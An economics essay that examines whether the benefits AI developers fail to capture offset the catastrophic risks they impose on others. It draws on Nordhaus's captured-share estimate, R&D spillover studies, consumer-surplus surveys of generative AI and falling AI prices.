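# Whether the uncaptured benefits of AI offset its uncaptured catastrophic risk

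## Two externalities that pull in opposite directions

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make decisions that mostly affect other people. If a new system speeds up the search for a drug, patients may gain far more from it than the company's shareholders do. If a new system helps a terrorist build a biological weapon, the company may go bankrupt, but nearly all of the dead will be people who had no part in the decision. According to standard economics, people do too little of an activity when outsiders get the benefits, and too much of it when outsiders suffer the harms. AI development has both features, so the two distortions might cancel out.

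### Externalities and how governments correct them

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker and does not affect what the decision-maker pays or earns. Externalities are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy, as Helbling explains in *What Are Externalities?* (2010), a primer from the International Monetary Fund.

The usual example of a harmful externality is a factory that pollutes a river. Suppose a dye factory earns $90 on the first tonne it makes each day, $80 on the second, and so on down to nothing on the tenth. Each tonne also does $30 of damage to a fishery downstream. The owner, who does not pay for the damage, makes ten tonnes. Someone who counted the damage as well would stop at seven, because the eighth tonne earns only $20 but does $30 of damage.

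That comparison uses the marginal effect of production, meaning the effect of one more unit, rather than the total effect of all units. The two can have opposite signs. Ten tonnes earn the factory $450 and cost the fishery $300, so the town is better off with the factory than without it. But the last three tonnes together earn only $30 and cost the fishery $90, so the town would be better off without them. The two effects are easy to confuse when discussing AI. The claim that "AI will do more good than harm" is about the total effect, so it can be true even if the next increase in speed, or the next skipped safety test, does more harm than good.

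A beekeeper has the opposite problem. Suppose the first hive earns $45 a season and each additional hive earns $5 less, so the tenth earns nothing. The bees from each hive also add $20 to the apple crop in a neighbour's orchard. The beekeeper stops at ten hives, but the two neighbours together would do best with fourteen, where the orchard's $20 gain from the last hive offsets the beekeeper's $20 loss. Research is similar because it adds to knowledge that other people use without paying the firm that produced it.

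In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by an amount equal to the harm they do to others. Helbling notes that the same logic supports a subsidy equal to the benefit that outsiders receive. These are called corrective, or Pigouvian, taxes and subsidies. A tax of $30 a tonne makes the eighth tonne unprofitable, so the factory owner stops at seven. A subsidy of $20 a hive leads the beekeeper to keep fourteen. Some economists replied that the parties can often settle the matter themselves. In Helbling's example, a landowner pays a polluter to emit less and recovers the money through higher rents. That can work between neighbours, but eight billion people cannot negotiate with an AI laboratory over the risk it imposes on them.

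### The catastrophic-risk externality

If a developer's new system works, the developer gains revenue and a higher valuation. If the system instead contributes to a catastrophe, the developer and the rest of the world both lose what they have. The catastrophic-risk externality is the part of the expected loss (the probability of the catastrophe times its size) that falls on people other than the developer.

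People can take too much extinction risk without being malicious or ignorant of the danger. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) describes a person with ordinary motives who must either deploy the largest model so far or try to cancel the project, and who believes there is a 1 percent chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. The person cares a lot about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their career, which cancelling would severely damage. Deploying therefore looks like the better choice. Grace argues more generally that most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so someone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

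Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risks they create. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he describes a hypothetical company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. He calls this a good bet for the company but a bad one for the world.

The arithmetic bears Weil out, though by less than one might expect. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, mentions that US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million. At that rate eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, against an expected profit of $50 billion. (An American figure is a high one to apply to the whole world. On the other hand, Weil would also count all future civilization, which this sum leaves out.)

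But the only benefit in Weil's bet is the company's own profit. If everyone else gains as much from the system as the company does, the expected benefit rises to $100 billion, and on these numbers the world would be better off in expectation if the company took the bet.

### The netting argument

The netting argument generalises that last step. It has four premises:

1. Developers keep only a small share of the benefits their systems create.
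2. Developers bear only a small share of the catastrophic risk their systems create.
3. Both effects attach to the same decision, so more of the benefit comes with more of the risk.
4. For that decision, the benefits that go to others are at least as large as the expected losses that fall on others.

If all four conditions hold, private developers are not clearly building AI too fast. If the benefits to others are strictly larger than the risks to others, developers are moving too slowly, and the right corrective policy is a subsidy.

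In symbols, let *B* be the expected benefit of one more step in development and *s* the captured share, the fraction of that benefit the developer keeps as profit. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that the step adds, *L* the size of the loss, and *r* the fraction of the loss that the developer bears. The net effect on everyone else is

(1 − *s*)*B* − (1 − *r*)*pL*.

Premise 4 holds when this number is zero or more. The first two premises are that *s* and *r* are small. If so, outsiders have a great deal at stake on both sides, but this does not determine the number's sign.

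In Weil's bet, the balance then depends heavily on *p*, the chance of extinction. If a developer captures 2 percent of the benefits it creates, close to the 2.2 percent that the economist William Nordhaus estimated for innovations in general, an expected profit of $50 billion implies $2.5 trillion in expected benefits, nearly all of it for other people. That is far more than the expected loss of $80 billion from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The two sides balance when the chance reaches about one in 33,000. At Grace's 1 percent, the expected loss is $800 trillion, more than three hundred times the benefit. People who agree on every other number can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts a given model's risk at one in a million and the other at one in a hundred.

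Premise 3 is easier to overlook. Suppose the beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard but also sting the apple pickers, and the stings from each hive do $20 of harm. Both effects come with the hive and offset each other exactly, so the government should leave the number of hives alone. Now suppose the beekeeper also owns the dye factory. The benefit to the orchard doesn't justify letting the factory pollute the river, because the owner could make less dye and still keep every hive. Training a more capable model may be like adding a hive, but releasing it without testing it first looks more like making the eighth tonne of dye.

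### Who says what

The idea that the benefits of AI might outweigh its risks, and so remove the case for a tax, appears in a parenthesis in a web comment. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) introduced a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with limited resources. A condensed version of the report argued that AI companies stand to earn enormous profits while society at large bears the costs of catastrophic risk, much as it bears the costs when chemical companies pollute rivers.

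Matthew Barnett replied under Barnes's post that this "seems wrong to me". Barnett wrote that AI, like any technology, has negative externalities, and is unusual only in that its good and bad effects will both be large. Barnett added that if the negative externalities are large "(and these are not outweighed by their positive externalities)", a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, could be the answer. Barnett did not say whether they are outweighed.

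Barnett also disputed premise 2. Developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so it is unclear to him that a rational and fully informed developer has any incentive to race dangerously. This objection has some merit, but less than it seems. A company of 5,000 people employs under a millionth of the world's population. Those employees care about their own survival, but they can rationally accept a small chance of death, in return for a large reward, that the other eight billion people would refuse for themselves. The objection is stronger when the danger is greater, since few executives would accept a 10 percent chance of dying in exchange for a larger company. Filan raised a similar doubt on AXRP, and Weil answered that catastrophe would still be orders of magnitude less bad for the companies than for the world.

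Barnett thinks the main danger is that nobody can easily predict what widespread AI will do over long periods, so developers may act unwisely even without bad incentives. This would call for research into AI's effects more than for a tax. The difficulty of prediction also limits the netting argument, because even if the two externalities cancelled perfectly, a developer that mistook a 1 percent risk for a one-in-a-million risk would still make the wrong choice.

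In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett comes out in favour of faster development, mainly for the sake of people now alive, and thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He would still clearly accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is much less conditional. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm a16z in June 2023, he calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" to people alive now and to those who come after them. He expects competition to drive prices down until customers "capture most of the generated value". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) cites Nordhaus for the claim that inventors keep about 2 percent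 of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He adds that any slowing of AI would cause deaths. A writer for Fortune (2023) responded by asking about the lives that AI might end.

Andreessen strongly supports premise 1 but offers little support for premise 4. He dismisses the idea that AI could decide to kill humanity as a "category error", which sets *p* close to zero for that kind of catastrophe and leaves almost no risk to weigh against the benefits. The 2023 essay does describe fast development as a way to "offset the real AI risks", by which he means mainly criminal misuse and Chinese dominance of the technology. But he is arguing that defenders armed with AI make the harm less likely, which would reduce *p*. That is different from claiming that large benefits make up for a given *p*.

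In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that "AI developers and their customers largely capture the benefits" of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice in the matter. This can be consistent with Andreessen's view, because Weil groups customers with developers and Andreessen groups them with society. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a system that is worth $200 a month to her. Weil's grouping counts the extra $180 as captured by the parties to the transaction. But the developer earns nothing from that $180, so for the question of whether developers do enough, it is a spillover, meaning value from an innovation that goes to customers, imitators, later inventors or the public. Weil's grouping does matter for fairness, since the subscriber, unlike the bystander, agreed to the deal.

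Lawyers and economists who have studied both distortions together tend not to say which is larger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that liability could deter companies from conduct that gives outsiders more expected benefit than expected harm, and they call for more study of which liability rules would avoid this. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, write that firms innovate too little when liability is too strong, because they are liable for the harms but do not collect the full gains, and that firms with strong rewards for breakthroughs and no liability race to market regardless of safety. They add that it is not easy for a regulator to know which of these problems the law should address.

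Weil's own answer addresses premise 3. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he accepts that AI development may have positive externalities but denies that this alone justifies letting developers pass their risks on to others. If a company can make its system much safer without making it much less useful, the benefits do not depend on taking the risk, and the company has no claim to be excused for the risk because of them.

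The following sections examine the premises in turn. They begin with the claim that developers keep little of the benefit, which can be measured, and review the evidence on innovations in general and then on AI. An analysis of a single decision then shows what it would take for benefit and risk to attach to the same choice and cancel. Developers bear only a small share of the risk, and the section on competition explains why a company that expects a rival to take the same gamble anyway has even less reason to hold back. Three sections then test whether the benefits to others match the expected losses. They cover economic models that weigh growth against extinction, irreversible losses, and what delay itself would destroy. The discussion ends with whether benefit and risk must come together, and what policy should do if they need not.

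## How much of an innovation's value its inventor keeps

According to premise 1 of the netting argument, AI developers keep only a small share of the benefits they create. Economists have long studied how much of an innovation's value its inventor keeps, and they agree that it is much less than the whole. But their estimates range from about 2 percent to nearly 40 percent, partly because they disagree about what counts as keeping value.

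### Where the rest of the value goes

Much of an innovation's value goes to customers. A new product is usually worth more to its buyers than they pay for it, and competition later pushes the price down. For example, a company that buys faster computers may gain far more in productivity than the computers cost.

Competitors also benefit, because they can learn from an innovation without paying for it. When one manufacturer releases a better memory chip, the others study it and improve their own. Methods spread the same way. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the examples of Henry Ford's assembly line, Geoffrey Hinton's AI algorithms and the World Health Organization's checklist for surgeons.

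Other people then build new inventions on the old ones. Smartphones made millions of apps possible, along with the ride-hailing industry. Ride-hailing also depends on satellite navigation, which would not work without Einstein's general theory of relativity, and Einstein had no practical way to charge Uber for his theory. These gains to later inventors are the hardest to measure because they are varied and can take decades to appear. The net effect on later inventors might even be negative. If researchers find the easy ideas first, each discovery leaves harder ones for whoever comes next, and Jones and Summers consider it an open question whether this outweighs the gains.

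Customers, unlike competitors and later inventors, are parties to the sale, and economists usually reserve the word externality for effects on people outside a transaction. Suppose a baker pays $10,000 for an oven worth $40,000 to her. Her $30,000 surplus gives the government no reason to subsidise her purchase, because she already counts that surplus when she decides to buy.

But the manufacturer first had to decide whether to develop the oven. Suppose the research costs $60 million and the ovens would be worth $200 million to bakers beyond the cost of making them. If the manufacturer expects to collect only $50 million of that, it will drop the project, and the world will miss out on a net gain of $140 million. This can happen even if nobody copies the oven and no bystander is affected. The netting argument should therefore count customer surplus as a benefit to others, like the orchard's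 gain from the beekeeper's bees.

### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

Andreessen's claim that inventors keep about 2 percent of an innovation's value comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004). Nordhaus studied US businesses from 1948 to 2001, using productivity and income figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He left out farms because land makes up so much of their capital.

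Nordhaus called the inventor's reward Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. It is the profit above a normal, risk-adjusted return on investment, including investment in research. A company that recovers only its research costs plus a normal return has made no Schumpeterian profit.

His model starts with a single invention. Suppose a pump costs $100 to make and competition holds its price at $100. Then an inventor finds a way to make it for $90. If the inventor captures a fraction *α* of the saving, the price falls to $90 + $10*α*. If *α* is 7 percent, the price is $90.70, so the inventor earns 70 cents on each pump and the customer saves $9.30.

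The inventor's profit then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method or work around it, and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumed that it shrinks at a steady rate *λ* of 20 percent a year, so after *t* years the inventor's share is *α*e^(−*λt*). The 70 cents falls to 26 cents after five years and to 9 cents after ten, while the pump remains $10 cheaper to make than it was before the invention.

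A whole economy contains many inventions of different ages. If productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the remaining profits on all of them add up to a margin over costs of

*αh* / (*λ* − *h*).

With *α* at 7 percent, *λ* at 20 percent and productivity growth of 1 percent a year, this comes to 0.37 percent, which means innovators as a group earn 37 cents of extra profit on every $100 of costs.

Nordhaus could not observe *α* directly, so he inferred it from how profits move with productivity. The larger the share of the gains inventors keep, the more profit margins should widen when productivity is growing fast. He measured this relationship in eight ways and got initial shares between 5.9 and 10.4 percent. Ten-year averages, which smooth out booms and recessions, gave slightly higher shares than yearly figures. This suggests that the estimates were not inflated by booms that raise productivity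 and profits together for reasons unrelated to invention. He settled on 7 percent as his central estimate.

That 7 percent applies only to the first year. To find the share over an invention's whole life, one compares the present value of the inventor's profits with the present value of all the benefits. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows at 3 percent a year (*g*) and discounted future money at 10 percent (*d*). A saving that is worth $1 in the first year, grows with the economy and lasts forever is then worth 1/(*d* − *g*), or $14.29, today. The inventor's part starts at 7 cents and erodes, so it is worth only 0.07/(*d* + *λ* − *g*), or 26 cents. Dividing the inventor's part by the total gives a lifetime captured share of

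*α*(*d* − *g*) / (*d* + *λ* − *g*),

which is 1.8 percent. Nordhaus reported 2.2 percent and did not print the formula he used for this last step. The average of his eight estimates of *α* is 8.3 percent, which does give 2.2 percent here, so he may have used that. His full range runs from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

Nordhaus tried to estimate the erosion rate from the same data but got impossible results, including negative rates. He instead took 20 percent from research on how long companies keep renewing their patents, and noted that other estimates range from 10 to 25 percent.

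The assumed erosion rate matters less than it might seem. With the initial share held at 7 percent, faster erosion lowers the lifetime share. But total profit in the data is fixed, so if profits disappear faster, inventors must have started with a larger share. Nordhaus therefore re-estimated the initial share for each erosion rate. In the table below, the lifetime shares come from the formula above, and the re-estimated initial shares are averages of his eight versions.

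| Yearly erosion of profits | Lifetime share if the initial share stays at 7% | Initial share, re-estimated | Lifetime share, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 2.6% |

The last column, which is consistent with the profits companies actually made, stays between 1.5 and 2.6 percent. The discount rate makes a bigger difference. Inventors collect their profits early, while the benefits to everyone else continue indefinitely, so giving the future more weight makes the captured share smaller. With an initial share of 7 percent and erosion of 20 percent, lowering the discount rate from 10 to 5 percent cuts the lifetime share from 1.8 to 0.6 percent.

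The share that inventors keep also varies widely between industries. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, contrasts drug companies, whose patents may let them keep a large part of the gains, with weather forecasting, where new knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it.

Nordhaus thought that internet companies would keep relatively little of the value of their ideas because rivals could easily copy them. His example was the online toy seller eToys, whose good ideas an established chain, Toys "R" Us, could quickly adopt. He calculated that a surge in the technology sector's productivity could justify a $5.8 trillion rise in its companies' value if entrepreneurs kept 90 percent of the gains, but only a $410 billion rise if they kept 7 percent. The companies' stock market value rose by close to the larger figure between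 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimates to major industries and again found that producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the gains.

### Whether 2.2 percent is too low

A commentator on the economics website Econlib wrote in 2004 that the low figure of 2.2 percent was unsurprising, because corporate profits are only 10 to 15 percent of GDP and much of that is the return on ordinary buildings and equipment. But the commentator doubted that the figure should be treated as exact and would have preferred a range.

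A more specific reason to think the figure is too low is that Nordhaus compared innovators' profits with the gains from all productivity growth, including growth that innovating companies did not produce. Some of it came from university science, inventions made abroad, and workers getting better at their jobs. If companies produced only half of the growth, they kept about 4.4 percent of the value they created, rather than 2.2 percent. This correction would have to be extreme to overturn premise 1, because companies would have kept half of the value they created only if they had produced less than a twentieth of productivity growth. Nordhaus's method also misses the productivity gains that American inventions bring to other countries, which makes the figure too high.

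The narrow definition of profit makes a much larger difference. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research, earns back $110 million in present value, and creates total benefits of $555 million. Its Schumpeterian profit is $10 million, or 2.2 percent of the net social gain of $455 million. But it collects $110 million, or 20 percent of the total benefits. Andreessen's ratio of 50:1 is roughly right if it compares what other people gain ($445 million) with what the company has left after paying for its research and capital ($10 million). The ratio of what other people gain to everything the company collects is about 4:1.

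### What society gets for a dollar of research

The company in that example creates about $5.50 of benefit for each dollar of research, which is close to what economists find. Early studies looked at single inventions. As Jones and Summers recount, the economist Zvi Griliches calculated in 1958 that hybrid corn had returned about $7 for every dollar of research. But economists rarely write case studies of failed inventions, so such results may overstate the return on research overall.

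Jones and Summers avoid this problem by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all innovation for one year and then carries out exactly the same projects a year late. The country saves one year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of GDP. But it is 1.8 percent poorer in every later year than it would have been, because that is how much income per person normally grows in a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of 1.8 percent costs 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of a year's GDP. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives

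0.36 / 0.027 = 13.3,

so each dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits on average. As a yearly return, that is 67 percent.

This calculation covers failed projects as well as successful ones, and gains to customers, imitators and later inventors. But like Nordhaus's, it attributes all growth to deliberate innovation, so Jones and Summers test several corrections. If the benefits of research take ten years to arrive, a dollar of research produces $8.10 in benefits. If new ideas are useless until companies buy equipment that embodies them, the cost of that equipment must be counted too, and each dollar spent on research and equipment produces as little as $4. If half of all growth would have happened without any investment, the benefits halve again.

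Other corrections raise the estimate. Official statistics have tended to understate how much products improve, and correcting for the bias that a government-appointed commission found in 1996 raises the return from $13.30 to $21.50. Counting longer lives and the gains in countries that adopt American inventions would raise it further. Jones and Summers conclude that a cautious estimate is about $5 per dollar. They write that getting below $4 is difficult, although combining their own corrections for equipment and free growth would give $2.

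Jones and Summers do not estimate how much of this benefit innovators keep. But a company that earned just enough to cover its research costs and a normal return would collect 7.5 percent of the benefit if each dollar spent on research produced $13.30, and 20 percent if it produced $5. These shares are well above 2.2 percent because they include the money that covers the company's costs.

### What the next dollar earns

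All of these figures are averages, but a company's decision to expand its research depends on the effect of the next dollar spent. If companies have already started the best projects, that dollar may do little for anyone, and the case for encouraging more research would be weak.

Jones and Summers reply that people are bad at predicting which projects will be the best. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted their later performance. The next project funded may therefore be about as good as the last one. Jones and Summers also used a standard model of economic growth to calculate the benefit of an extra dollar of research spending, under various assumptions about how quickly returns diminish. The benefit ranged from $3.70 to $11.40. The lowest figure assumes that doubling research spending would raise innovative output by only 17 percent.

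There is also direct evidence from companies. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) examines how extra research by some US firms affected other companies. It uses changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others, to study increases in research that did not happen merely because a field had become more promising.

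A company's research can help or hurt other companies. If two companies use similar technology, each can learn from the other's research. If they sell to the same customers, one company's better product takes sales from the other, which economists call business stealing. In an extreme case, a machinery maker that cuts its costs slightly below everyone else's might take over the entire market. Its profits would be enormous, but society would gain only the small reduction in costs. The private return on research can therefore be higher than the social return, and companies can do too much research as well as too little.

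Bloom and colleagues distinguished the two effects by measuring separately how similar companies were in their patents and in the markets they sold in. They found that the benefits of shared technology clearly outweighed business stealing. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the analysis with more companies and data up to 2015. The table shows both results alongside the average return from Jones and Summers.

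| Research covered | Private return | Social return | Private return as a share of social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 705 US companies, early 1980s to 2001 (next dollar) | 20.7% | 55.0% | 38% |
| 1,985 US companies, 1985 to 2015 (next dollar) | 13.6% | 57.7% | 24% |
| All US research (average) | not estimated | 67% | – |

The drop in the private return between the first two rows probably reflects the different sample more than any change over time. In the newer data, both returns were about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

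The newer figures can be broken down further. When a company's own stock of research grows by 1 percent, its output rises by 0.015 percent. When companies with similar technology expand their research by 1 percent, its output rises by 0.231 percent. The median company sells $2.345 worth of goods a year for each dollar of its research stock, so the social return is

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent.

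The private return leaves out what other companies learn but includes what the company takes from them. When competitors expand their research by 1 percent, a company loses 0.086 percent of its market value. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss, 0.043 percent, is output that moves to the competitors. The private return is then

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent.

So about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points come from business stealing, and only 3.5 are new output. By this measure companies keep just 6 percent of the new value they create, but their incentive to do research is about four times as strong as that suggests, because they also gain at their rivals' expense. Business stealing partly offsets the spillovers that leave companies with too little reason to invent. On average the spillovers are much larger, with other companies gaining about 54 points from shared technology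 and losing 10 to business stealing. The balance could differ in a particular industry, especially where several companies are racing for the same prize.

These calculations treat all companies as equally large and equally connected to one another, which they are not. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms produces lower social returns, because those firms work more in technological niches. But the studies mostly leave out customer surplus and benefits that appear decades later in distant fields, so the true social return may well be higher.

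Even so, the netting argument depends heavily on which estimate is used. In the newer data, each dollar a company gains from extra research comes with about $3.20 for everyone else, net of its rivals' losses. If that ratio held in Weil's bet, where the company's expected profit is $50 billion, the benefits to others would be about $160 billion rather than nearly $2.5 trillion. The extinction risk at which outsiders break even would fall from one in 33,000 to about one in 490,000. The larger benefit figure is right only if the $50 billion is what the company has left after recovering its research costs and a normal return on them.

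## How much of AI's value its developers keep

The company data behind the estimates above end in 2015, before chatbots were sold commercially. For AI, economists have mainly measured how much ordinary users gain beyond what they pay, which is only part of the value. Estimates of these gains, compared with developers' revenue, imply that developers collect between 7 percent and about 75 percent of the value, depending on what one counts.

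### What users would want for giving it up

Many chatbots are free, so their price is a poor measure of what they are worth. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) instead asked Americans who use generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that write text or make images) whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average payment users would require.

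In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that the answers measure what users gain on top of the price, because a subscriber who gives up AI also stops paying for it. Nguyen's update for July 2026 puts the total at $183 billion.

In an earlier estimate, Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Americans had gained roughly $97 billion from AI in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reprints the passage. Collis's slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, show the calculation, which multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. Collis dates the survey behind the $98 figure to the end of 2024. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the same $98 average for July 2025, and in a smaller survey in December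 2024 they found that half of users would have given up AI for about 50 cents. The $97 billion may therefore combine the number of users in 2024 with the value users placed on AI in 2025, which would probably make it too high.

All of these totals depend on the small group of users who value AI most. In March 2026 half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and in the data on Collis's slides 44 percent would have done so for $1, but 12 percent refused even $500. The calculation treats each of those who refused as wanting exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. The total is too low if some of them would want thousands of dollars, and too high if some refused because they disliked the question or didn't take it seriously.

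Nobody in the 2026 survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when the choice is real, though it isn't obvious in which direction. For Facebook, Collis reports that people facing a real choice asked for 3.5 times as much as people answering a hypothetical question. The count of users also leaves out everyone over 64, which makes the total too low.

*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, argues that the $172 billion is five to ten times too high. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a 2002 review of many such experiments found an average ratio of about seven. Dividing by seven leaves about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same review, but reply that what people demand to give something up is the right measure when they already have it. That is reasonable if the question is how much worse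 off Americans would be without today's AI. But the netting argument is about the next step in development, and nobody has the next model yet, so what people would pay to get it may be the better measure.

Two of stevenc81's other objections are weaker. The blogger argues that the average value can't be $124.50 when about 94 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users decline to pay $20 a month. But those users can have the free version, so their choice shows only that the paid version isn't worth $20 a month more to them. The blogger would also halve the estimate because people could fall back on search engines and Wikipedia. But survey respondents would still have had both, so their answers already allow for that.

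### What developers collect

The table compares what American consumers gain with what developers earn. The last column is revenue divided by the sum of revenue and consumers' gains.

| What counts | Consumers' gain | Revenue | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, US revenue of four companies | $97 billion | $7 billion | 7% |
| 2025, worldwide revenue from consumers | $116 billion | $14.2 billion | 11% |
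| 2025, all US revenue, including from businesses | $116 billion | $49 billion | 30% |
| 2025, the same revenue, with consumers' gain divided by seven | $17 billion | $49 billion | 75% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the worldwide estimate of $14.2 billion as an upper limit because they had no reliable American figure. The estimate leaves out sales to businesses, which are a large part of the market. OpenAI alone took in $13.07 billion from all its customers in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

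The $49 billion comes from stevenc81, who added about $12 billion of consumer subscriptions to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that American businesses spent $37 billion on AI. Using this total makes the comparison lopsided because it includes what businesses pay for AI but not what they gain beyond the price, and they would probably not buy AI if they expected no gain. If each dollar they spent brought them $2 of value on top of its cost, the 30 percent in the table would fall to about 20 percent.

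Business sales matter even more in 2026. Subscriptions made up less than 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and about a third of revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's IPO filing. A survey of consumers therefore misses most of the benefit to Anthropic's customers.

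Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. If two thirds of both companies' revenue is American, they earn about $72 billion a year in the United States at that rate. Consumers gain $183 billion, so the companies' share of the combined $255 billion is about 28 percent.

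These are shares of total value, but the netting argument depends on the share of added value that developers keep. Between July 2025 and July 2026, American consumers' annual gain rose by $67 billion. The two companies' annual worldwide revenue rose by about $89 billion, of which perhaps $59 billion was American. By that rough measure, developers collected close to half of the combined increase. The measure again ignores what businesses gained, so the true share is lower, but it suggests that developers have recently kept more of the added value than the totals imply.

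Companies also don't keep all their revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its third-quarter revenue on computing power and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and some of that money becomes profit for chip and cloud companies. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, and it spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned. Measured by current profit, neither company keeps any of the value it creates.

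Current profit is a poor measure for companies that are spending now to earn later. Investors' expectations are a little more informative. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion and the money it has raised at $130 billion. The difference, $1.37 trillion, is roughly what investors expect the company to earn beyond a normal return on their investment. If that were Nordhaus's 2.2 percent of the value created, Anthropic's work would be worth about $62 trillion, around twice the yearly output of the American economy. Either investors expect benefits on that scale, or they expect Anthropic to keep far more than 2.2 percent, or they are paying too much, as buyers of technology shares did in the late 1990s.

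### How the value gets away

A developer can charge a high price for a new capability only briefly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

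Suppose a new capability earns $1 billion in its first quarter, and its price then falls by 47 percent a quarter while usage stays constant. It earns $530 million in the second quarter, $281 million in the third, and about $2.1 billion in total. If its revenue instead fell by 20 percent a year, the rate at which Nordhaus assumed that inventors' profits erode, it would earn about $20 billion.

The comparison exaggerates the developer's problem, because customers use more AI when it gets cheaper and the cost of running a model also falls. If costs fall as fast as prices, the developer's percentage margin stays the same. But Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a capability appears, by 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology remove it.

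The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users rather than an improvement in technology. This makes little difference to premise 1 because users receive the value either way, although investors can stop funding a subsidy.

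Competing models are close enough in quality to limit how much more any one developer can charge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, made without knowing which model wrote them. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, OpenAI's scored 1,481, and that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scored 1,424. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. A customer who is nearly indifferent between two products has little reason to pay much more for one of them.

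Some developers, such as DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines without paying the developer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced models. A developer that stopped improving its model would therefore soon be competing with free models of similar quality.

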